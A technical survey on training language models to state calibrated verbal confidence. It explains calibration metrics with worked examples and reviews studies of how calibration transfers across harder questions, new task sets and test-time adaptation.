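# How trained verbal confidence carries over to new tasks, formats and languages, and through later training

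## Stated confidence, how it is trained, and what counts as transfer

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives, in its output, that its answer is correct, either as a number or as a phrase such as "fairly sure". Most papers call it verbalized confidence. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, is asked for 952 − 55, answers 897 and states a confidence of 61%. People can read stated confidence without access to the model's internals, and a program can use it to pass doubtful questions to a person or a larger model, but both uses depend on its being accurate.

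Researchers have tried confidence fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. The training questions are a narrow sample of what people will later ask, so much of the method's value depends on whether the skill carries over to harder questions, other subjects and other languages, and whether it lasts through the developer's later training.

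### Measuring stated confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five, and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
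| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For the ten answers it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect. ECE has no sign, so many studies also report average confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error. In the example this is 0.75 − 0.60, or 15 points of overconfidence. ECE also depends on the bin boundaries, which is one reason ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score.

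The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower is better, but even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero unless it is certain every time. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on what the model states, and it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. A score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one is called a proper scoring rule.

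Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

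The same ten answers come out quite differently if one changes only the numbers that the model writes beside them.

| Confidence written on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the others | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Replacing 90% with 80% and 60% with 40% corrects the calibration completely but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. A model's stated confidence can also become badly calibrated while its ranking of its own answers stays intact.

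The bottom row shows why ECE should never be reported alone. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a point that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also make in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, report a case close to this, in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence on every problem. The ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but the confidence was of no use for finding the mistakes.

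### Confidence that the model does not write

Much of the literature on "model confidence" measures something other than the confidence a model states in writing. The answer probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the tokens (word pieces) of the answer. It needs no extra training, but it measures uncertainty about wording as well as about fact. Lin and colleagues point out that when a claim can be paraphrased in many ways, each paraphrase can have a low probability. They also used an "indirect logit", which is the probability of the token "True" after a true-or-false question is appended to the model's answer. Other versions use "yes". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right, while the model stays fixed.

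These signals can disagree about the very same answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it by RLVR, reinforcement learning that rewards only a verifiably correct final answer. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one paragraph, the model then got 63.0% right. They read its confidence in several ways:

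| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model when prompted | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe on the final layer | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Separate language model trained as a classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The written confidence gets exactly the scores a model would get by writing 100% every time. The answer probability is just as inflated, yet it ranks the answers better than anything else in the table. The probe has a small calibration error, but its ranking is not far from chance. The comparison is uneven because the probe and the classifier were trained on questions paired with the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, while the written confidence had no such training. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated answer probability to the reasoning that precedes the answer, since a model that has already settled on an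 answer there is nearly certain to repeat it. A result for a probe or a token probability therefore does not establish anything about stated confidence, and one has to check which of them a study measured.

### Models without confidence training

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check of off-the-shelf models. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and gave six English question sets to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

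That average combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. On 86 logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86%, but its accuracy was 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, its stated confidence was 79% and its accuracy was 93%. The direction of the error depends on how hard the questions are for the model answering them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 97% of the same logic problems with a stated confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident on the set where GPT-4o was overconfident.

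Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty and nothing else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. At one year, the hardest setting, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. At 20 years they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. This pattern, long known in people, is called the hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes with difficulty but less than accuracy does. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect remained in the responses that showed no sign of it. It was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared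 with 0.48 for the other six.

The problem persists in newer models. ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished four-choice questions, on which random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. In tests of 15 models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident in all four of the benchmark's categories. Calibration also varies a good deal by subject. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested 12 models and found the large ones nearly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions with open answers, the ECE of the same 12 models ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

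Small models mostly state the same high confidence whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports in its background section that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%. Stated confidence was also concentrated near the top of the scale when the answers were wrong.

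In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its success on open conjectures in geometry before attempting them, rather than state its confidence in a finished answer. Over the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the mean forecast was 62%, but the model solved only nine (10%). The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. AUROC was 0.71, but that figure is rough with only nine successes, and the model had picked the problems itself, keeping those it gave at least even odds. The forecasts had some value for choosing which problems to work on, but almost none as probabilities.

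### Ways to train it

The true probability that a given answer is right is unknown, so every method of confidence fine-tuning needs a substitute for it. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. They divided arithmetic into sub-tasks, sampled 100 questions from each, and trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with the percentage it had got right on that sub-task. The method is simple but sometimes produces unreasonable targets. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 gets a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

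Measuring accuracy separately for each question avoids this. Wang and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question and set the confidence target for each answer to the average of the share that are right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The model learns to state low confidence after its own wrong answers, but the training leaves out the reasoning that led to them so that the model doesn't learn to repeat the mistake.

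Confidence targets can be based on agreement among sampled answers instead of on accuracy alone. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sample several answers to each question, take the most frequent one, and measure the share of samples that agree with it. They then train the model to state how often answers with that level of agreement are correct, rather than the share itself, because a model can be consistently wrong. After training, the model gives its answer and confidence in a single response, without repeated sampling. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from a preregistered attempt with the small model Gemma 3 4B, and a positive one only from a later, unplanned analysis.

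Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object to such substitutes in general because accuracy by group treats all questions in the group as equally hard, and sampling takes a lot of compute and is noisy. Their alternative works directly on the confidence tokens and needs only graded examples. When the model is about to write its percentage, its output layer gives a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of the Brier scores for these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing 90 and a 30% chance of writing 50. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.64, and training reduces it by moving probability towards lower numbers. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model writes the number nearest to its true chance of being right, even though no single example contains that number.

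The remaining approach is reinforcement learning, which Damani and colleagues use, for example. The model produces its own answers and confidences and receives a reward that scores both.

### What counts as transfer

A distribution shift is any difference between the questions used in training and those the model answers afterwards. The new questions may be harder or easier, which usually changes the model's overall accuracy (a base-rate shift). They may cover another subject, such as law after trivia, be in another language, or require a free answer where training used multiple choice. The user may also ask for confidence in another way, in words such as "high" and "low" or by having the model pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Finally, the model itself may change if its developer trains it for another purpose after the confidence fine-tuning.

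For each of these, good calibration on the new questions does not by itself show transfer, because the model might have been well calibrated on them before training. The first comparison is therefore with the same model before confidence fine-tuning, on the same questions. Accuracy has to be compared too, because an overconfident model that gets more answers right will have a lower ECE even if its confidence has not changed. Xiong and colleagues saw this when step-by-step prompting raised accuracy while the stated numbers stayed between 80% and 100%. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring confidence on a fixed set of answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured accuracy before and after training and found practically no change. Confidence training can change accuracy, though. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a model only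 on confidence labels and found that it began to check its work at greater length when its confidence was low, and that its accuracy rose.

The other comparison is with a constant guess. Untrained models are mostly overconfident, so training that merely lowers every number will reduce ECE on almost any hard set, even if the model has learned nothing about individual questions. A constant guess does the same and has an AUROC of 0.5. Lin and colleagues use the constant that scores best on the training questions, which is a fair baseline because it uses no information about the new ones. A stricter baseline is the model's actual accuracy *p* on the new questions, which has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). On the 87 conjectures this constant would score 0.093, far better than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's 0.351, although it could not have helped anyone choose which conjecture to try first.

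## Questions harder or easier than those trained on

Confidence fine-tuning teaches a model, among other things, roughly how often it answers the training questions correctly. The model will be right less often on harder questions and more often on easier ones, so its stated confidence has to fall or rise to match if it is to stay calibrated. Elementary probability theory shows when this should happen automatically and when it can't.

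### Why a change in accuracy breaks calibration

Suppose the model has an internal signal about each of its answers, such as how familiar the question looks, and fine-tuning teaches it to convert that signal into a percentage. The conversion is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so that 80% means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given signal is right are

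odds = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (frequency of the signal among right answers) / (frequency of the signal among wrong answers),

where *a* is the accuracy on the training questions. A perfectly trained model states exactly these odds. Now give it harder questions, on which its accuracy is *b*. If right answers still produce each signal as often as they did in training, and wrong answers do too, the second factor stays the same and only the first changes. Therefore

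true odds = stated odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)].

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the odds of being right on an average question fall from 1.5 to 0.43, so the correction factor is 2/7. An answer given with 80% confidence has stated odds of 4, but its true odds are 4 × 2/7, or 1.14, which is a probability of 53%.

Here is the same case in whole numbers, with 100 answers in each set. The model has a strong signal on 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It has learned to state 80% confidence when the signal is strong and 30% when it is weak.

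| Questions | Answers at 80% | Of these, right | Answers at 30% | Of these, right | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60% | 60% |
| Harder | 45 | 24 (53%) | 55 | 6 (11%) | 30% | 52.5% |

AUROC is 0.75 in both rows. It compares the model's confidence in right answers with its confidence in wrong ones, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. The model still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but both of its confidence numbers are far too high.

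Mean confidence falls because strong signals become rarer, but only by 7.5 points, while accuracy falls by 30. This is the hard-easy effect, and here it arises in a model that was perfectly calibrated on its training questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect after they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that includes the Brier score. From MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, to the harder MinervaMath, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%. They attribute this to the model's tendency to write only a few high numbers. That tendency surely contributes, but the table shows that confidence would still fall less than accuracy in a model without it.

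Such a lag sets a minimum for ECE. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is the average of the gaps in the confidence bins, with overconfident bins counted as positive and underconfident ones as negative. ECE averages the same gaps without their signs, so they can't cancel, and ECE is never smaller than the size of that difference. For the harder questions in the table, the minimum is 52.5 − 30 = 22.5 points, and the ECE is exactly 0.225 because both confidence values are too high.

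If *k* is the correction factor, the gap between stated and true probability is largest for middling confidence and cannot exceed |1 − √*k*| / (1 + √*k*), which is 30 percentage points when *k* = 2/7. An ECE well above this limit is a sign that something other than the overall accuracy has changed.

### When the signals themselves change

Accuracy can also fall because the new set has more questions of the kind the model already found hard. Suppose the strong signal appears on 10 of 100 new answers and the weak one on 90, but answers with each signal are right as often as they were in training. The model then gets 8 of the first group right and 27 of the second. Accuracy falls from 60% to 35%, and mean confidence falls to 35% with it. The model stays calibrated, but this time AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.60, because most answers now have the same confidence. Calibration carries over only if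 the model was calibrated at each level of the signal in training. If it was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors cancelled in training, they will no longer cancel when the mix changes.

In the worst case, the relationship between confidence and correctness reverses. TruthfulQA's questions are written to attract common misconceptions, so a false answer can seem familiar because many people repeat it. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, measured stated confidence on the multiple-choice version. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.57 on school mathematics and 0.30 on TruthfulQA, so on TruthfulQA the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Correcting for the base rate cannot fix this, and the training does not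 guarantee any particular result.

Real test sets mix all three kinds of change. AUROC helps to tell them apart because it stays the same under a pure base-rate shift, where only the proportion of right answers changes.

### GPT-3 on arithmetic

To their knowledge, Lin and colleagues were the first to teach a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They designed their experiment around a shift in difficulty. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks, divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers are written. A program generates the questions and grades the answers.

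In "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words", the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on Add-subtract, a set of about 10,000 questions on addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences, each with one right answer. It was then tested on two other sets. Multi-answer has questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Multiply-divide has questions on multiplication, division, remainders and percentages, each with one right answer. GPT-3's median accuracy across the tasks was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, so to be calibrated on Multi-answer it had to state much higher confidence than in training. Multiply-divide was somewhat harder than the training set.

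All figures below are percentages, and lower is better. MAD is the paper's binned calibration error, which is like ECE except that each bin holds the same number of answers. The constant is the baseline fitted to the training questions.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, MAD | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
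| Answer probability, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence "generalizes well" to both sets. The Multi-answer results, in the left half of the table, support this. Stated confidence did better than the other three methods on both measures, and its calibration error was about half that of the constant. The two token probabilities were far too low, which is unsurprising for the answer probability when many different answers would be right. On Multiply-divide, however, both token probabilities did better than stated confidence. Stated confidence had the worst calibration error of the four methods, more than twice that of the constant, and only matched the constant on the Brier score.

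The constant is GPT-3's mean accuracy on the training set, so its MAD is the difference in accuracy between the training set and each test set, as Lin and colleagues note in a footnote. Together with the constant's Brier scores, these differences imply mean accuracies of about 26% in training, 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. A constant equal to the true accuracy on each test set would therefore have had a Brier score of about 24.5 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. Stated confidence beat this stricter baseline on Multi-answer with a score of 22.0, which is possible only if the model distinguished between questions. It did worse than the baseline on Multiply-divide.

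These accuracies also show how much of the error a change in the base rate could explain. For Multi-answer, the correction factor is about 3.8 and the ceiling about 32 points, so a base-rate shift could easily explain the observed error of 16.4. Lin and colleagues also found the model underconfident there, as the formula predicts. For Multiply-divide, the shift in difficulty was smaller, with a factor of about 0.6 and a ceiling of only 12.5 points, yet the observed error was larger, at 19.0. Some of the excess may be error that the model already had on its training set, but the signals it had learned for addition probably also meant something different for division.

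A version that expressed confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage gives another reason to doubt any single column. On Multi-answer, its Brier score was 29.0 and its calibration error (MAD) was 24.0, both worse than with numbers. On Multiply-divide, the scores were 12.7 and 10.6, clearly better than with numbers, though the calibration error was still higher than the constant's 8.5.

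Lin and colleagues then swapped the sets and trained on Multiply-divide. Transfer to Add-subtract was fair, with a Brier score of 17.0 for stated numbers against 20.1 for the constant, although the constant again had the lower MAD (8.5 against 9.9). Accuracy on Multi-answer was almost 40 points higher than on the new training set, and the stated numbers had a MAD of 40.7, worse than the constant's 39.5 and the untrained answer probability's 33.7. The version with words did better, but its MAD was still very large at 30.2. Lin and colleagues point out that the new training set included few examples of confidence above 50%, and that GPT-3 seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training, which would make it hard for the model to raise its stated confidence on easier questions.

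To check whether GPT-3 had learned only a shallow rule such as "large numbers are hard", Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores were 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide. GPT-3's confidence stated in numbers beat both scores, but its confidence stated in words, which they chose for this comparison, was barely better on Multi-answer. GPT-3 therefore used more than these surface features, though its margin on Multi-answer depends on whether it states confidence in numbers or words.

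They also achieved similar calibration without fine-tuning. With 50 random examples from Add-subtract in the prompt, calibration on both test sets came close to that of the fine-tuned model, which had seen about 2,700. Calibration was poor with only a handful of examples and began to improve at about 25. They measured confidence as a weighted average over the model's five most probable tokens, which is not quite what the model would write. They take the result as evidence that GPT-3 already had features related to its chance of being right and needed the examples only to learn how to use those features. Fifty examples cover very little of CalibratedMath, so the model could hardly have built such features from the prompt.

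### From easier to harder questions in newer models

Jang and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence on school mathematics questions, then tested them on harder problems. They sampled ten solutions to each training question from GSM8K, used the share that were correct as the confidence label, and trained the models to write that number after their answer. This method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), computes the loss only on the confidence tokens and trains only a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights). About 750 questions were enough. They tested the models on GSM8K itself, MATH-500, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. All figures are for stated confidence, before and after training.

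| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GSM8K | 69% → 71% | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 65% → 69% | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| | MATH-500 | 41% → 57% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GSM8K | 68% → 70% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 52% → 57% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| | MATH-500 | 55% → 56% | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

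ECE fell in every case, which Jang and colleagues present as transfer. The remaining calibration error depends a good deal on accuracy. ARC-Challenge differs from GSM8K in subject and format but is about as hard for Llama, and the model's ECE is as good there as on the training questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy is 15 points lower and its ECE is three times as large.

Accuracy does not fully explain the calibration error, though. The Qwen model is right about equally often on ARC-Challenge and MATH-500, but its ECE is more than twice as large on MATH-500. A pure base-rate shift of that size could add at most 14 points to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. AUROC also fell on both new sets for both models, which a pure base-rate shift would not cause. For Qwen on MATH-500, AUROC is no higher than before training, so the model learned to state lower confidence there without getting better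 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two further comparisons make the improvement less impressive. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 15 points during confidence training, which alone would account for about half of the 30-point drop in its ECE. Both models also had worse Brier scores on MATH-500 after training than they would have had by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's true accuracy. Llama scored 0.306 and Qwen 0.263, while the constant would score about 0.246 for either model (lower is better).

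Jang and colleagues also ran a control in which they assigned the confidence labels at random, so the labels carried no information about which questions are hard. Llama's ECE on GSM8K still fell from 0.21 before any training to about 0.11, only 0.05 worse than with the correct labels. Part of the gain therefore does not depend on learning which questions are hard.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, studied the move from easy to hard questions of the same kind. They used ordinary training on the right answers to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, the easier part of a set of science exam questions, and tested it on the harder part, ARC-Challenge, and two other sets. They measured the probability the model gave to the answer letters A, B, C and D, and the model never wrote a confidence. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about stated confidence, but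 it shows the same mechanism in answer probability, which people often use in its place.

The EUA-Cal method is based on the observation that calibration is best early in such training and then worsens, while accuracy hardly improves. On SciQ, another set of science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between the early and late steps, but its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. EUA-Cal keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalizes the later model for moving away from it. One penalty compares the two models' answer probabilities. The other compares the later model's probabilities with probabilities derived from how close each question is, in the early model's internal representation, to the typical question with each answer.

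| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (training set's own test questions) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 92.7% | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 92.2% | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 77.6% | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 0.254 | 73.1% | 0.125 |

The ECE rises as accuracy falls in both halves of the table. Calibration carries over almost unchanged from ARC-Easy to SciQ, a different set that is equally easy for the model. EUA-Cal roughly halves the ECE on the hard sets, but the ECE still rises as accuracy falls. When Xie and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge itself, EUA-Cal reached an ECE of 0.036 there at an accuracy of 80.9%. Harder questions thus did not prevent good calibration when the model had trained on questions of that difficulty.

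### Re-estimating accuracy from graded answers

If only the base rate has shifted, the formula can correct the confidence using just the accuracy on the new questions, *b*, which can be estimated by grading a random sample of answers. For *n* answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*). This margin is widest at *b* = 0.5, where about 385 graded answers estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points and about 96 estimate it to within 10.

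How precisely it is worth estimating *b* depends on the use. In the earlier example, where a stated 80% should be 53%, an error of 5 points in *b* either way puts the corrected figure between 47% and 59%. An error of 10 points puts it between 40% and 64%. Even then, the corrected figure is at most 13 points from 53%, while the original 80% is 27 points away.

The same correction applies to any change in accuracy, including one caused by moving to a language in which the model gets fewer questions right, as long as the signals kept their meaning. To test whether they did, one can compare the formula's predictions with the graded sample at each confidence level. The formula predicts that answers stated at 80% will be right 53% of the time and those stated at 30% will be right 11% of the time. If the graded answers clearly disagree with the predictions, the signals have changed meaning, and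 one has to fit a new conversion from stated to actual probability, which takes more data than estimating a single number.

Temperature scaling, a widely used correction, is poorly suited to a base-rate shift. It divides the log odds by a constant, which moves every number towards 50% or every number away from it, but never across it. A base-rate shift moves every number in the same direction. To bring 80% down to 53%, temperature scaling has to pull strongly towards 50%, which also raises 30% when it should fall to 11%. Platt scaling fits a curve with both a slope and an offset, so it can move every number in the same direction.

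Hedna and colleagues tried both on Llama 3.2 3B, using 1,600 graded answers for each fit. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.17 to 0.02 by mapping every answer to a value between 56% and 61%, close to the model's accuracy of 58%. The AUROC before scaling was 0.51, so stated confidence carried almost no information about which answers were correct. A nearly constant value was therefore appropriate, though Hedna and colleagues describe the scaling as destroying information.

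A threshold for accepting or refusing answers has the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that sets such a threshold from graded examples to keep the error rate among accepted answers within a budget. The method refused every easy test question when the threshold was set on hard examples, but accepted all of them, with an error rate of 0.8%, when it was set on easy ones. It refused every hard test question when the threshold was set on easy examples, but according to the paper this was true almost by construction, because the likelihood of the answer defined both the difficulty and the threshold. That likelihood is again a token measure, not stated confidence.

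### Adapting without graded answers

Grading takes time and is sometimes impossible, but confidence alone is not enough to determine the new accuracy. In the example from the beginning, strong signals fell from 60 in 100 answers to 45. If right and wrong answers each still produce strong signals as often as before, the new accuracy is 30%. But if the mix of questions changed, and answers with strong signals are still right 80% of the time and those with weak signals 30%, the new accuracy is 0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 30%, or 52.5%. The ungraded answers are identical in the two cases, so telling the cases apart requires either graded answers or a second source of information about correctness.

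Hedna and colleagues use the model's own judgement as that second source. Their method, SECL, changes the model while it is in use (test-time training). It is based on the observation that many models judge an answer more accurately when asked whether it is true than when they state their confidence along with it. The procedure has four steps.

1. A statistical test monitors how uncertain the model's output probabilities are from one question to the next. A sustained rise sets off an alarm, on the assumption that a new kind of question has arrived.
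2. For the next 50 questions, a frozen copy of the original model judges each answer. The score is the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct, relative to the scores of alternative answers. The comparison is needed because models tend to agree with any answer put before them.
3. If this self-check and the stated confidence differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, the method trains a small LoRA adapter on that question. The target moves half of the way towards the self-check, and the difference counts for no more than 15 points. With a stated 85% and a self-check of 30%, the target is 77.5%.
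4. The changes accumulate over the whole stream of questions.

The model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and Hedna and colleagues average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Their measure of stated confidence therefore depends partly on token probabilities.

Four models were tested on a stream of 2,000 questions, with 500 each from GSM8K, the general knowledge test MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order.

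| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL | AUROC of the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8B | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

SECL lowered ECE by 56% to 78%, and accuracy stayed within one point. Its ECE was also lower than that of the self-check it learned from. But AUROC, which measures ranking, fell in three of the four models and ended well below the self-check's in all four. For Gemma and Phi, the Brier scores with SECL were 0.254 and 0.251, worse than the 0.250 and 0.223 they would get by always stating a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

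The ECE over the whole stream also understates miscalibration on individual question sets. Gemma got only 18% of the GSM8K questions right and about 73% on ARC-Challenge. After SECL, its ECE was 0.356 on GSM8K, 0.144 on ARC-Challenge, 0.054 on MMLU and 0.210 on TruthfulQA. These average 0.19, but the ECE of the pooled answers is 0.056 because overconfidence on some sets cancels underconfidence on others within the same bin. Measured set by set, the improvement is about 30% for Gemma, instead of 78%, and still about 60% for the smaller Llama. On ARC-Challenge, the easiest set for both models, SECL made calibration slightly worse.

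The order of the questions also matters. When the four sets were put in reverse order, the improvement in the pooled ECE shrank to 16% for the larger Llama and 31% for Phi, but was still 60% for the smaller Llama.

Hedna and colleagues describe the method as needing no labels, and its updates use none. But the self-check has a setting that controls how strongly it separates the answer from the alternatives, and they fixed it for each model after exploratory runs. For the smaller Llama, the chosen value gave the self-check an ECE of 0.065, while the value they chose for Gemma and Phi would have given it 0.169, no better than the untrained stated confidence. Detecting that difference requires graded answers. A poor source of guidance can also make calibration worse. When they replaced the self-check with the agreement among ten sampled answers, the ECE rose to 0.432, two and a half times its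 value without adaptation. For Qwen2.5 3B, the self-check was no better calibrated than the stated confidence at any setting they tried, and the method brought no improvement.

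## How many graded examples are needed, and how varied

Correcting confidence for a change in accuracy takes about a hundred graded answers, but training a model to give useful confidence takes more. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that about a thousand graded examples were enough to beat methods without training, and that the confidence remained useful on subjects and tasks missing from the training data. However, the examples came from 16 question sets, and the models did not write their confidence down.

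### From graded answers to a probability

Kapoor and colleagues used six models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The models answered questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open answers against reference answers, while grading multiple-choice answers only required matching letters. Each model then learned to predict these grades from the question and the answer.

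The paper compares three ways of doing this. The first is a probe, here a small neural network that takes the model's last-layer activations as input. The second adds LoRA, so that training can also change the model's activations. The third, "LoRA + Prompt", replaces the probe with a question to the model about whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The confidence is the probability of "ii" divided by the combined probability of "i" and "ii".

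Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graded examples from datasets covering subjects including school science, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and mathematics. They held out 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They tested the models on MMLU, which was not in the training data, in both its usual multiple-choice form and an open form without the answer choices. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple choice, but good results on the open questions required both LoRA and the prompt.

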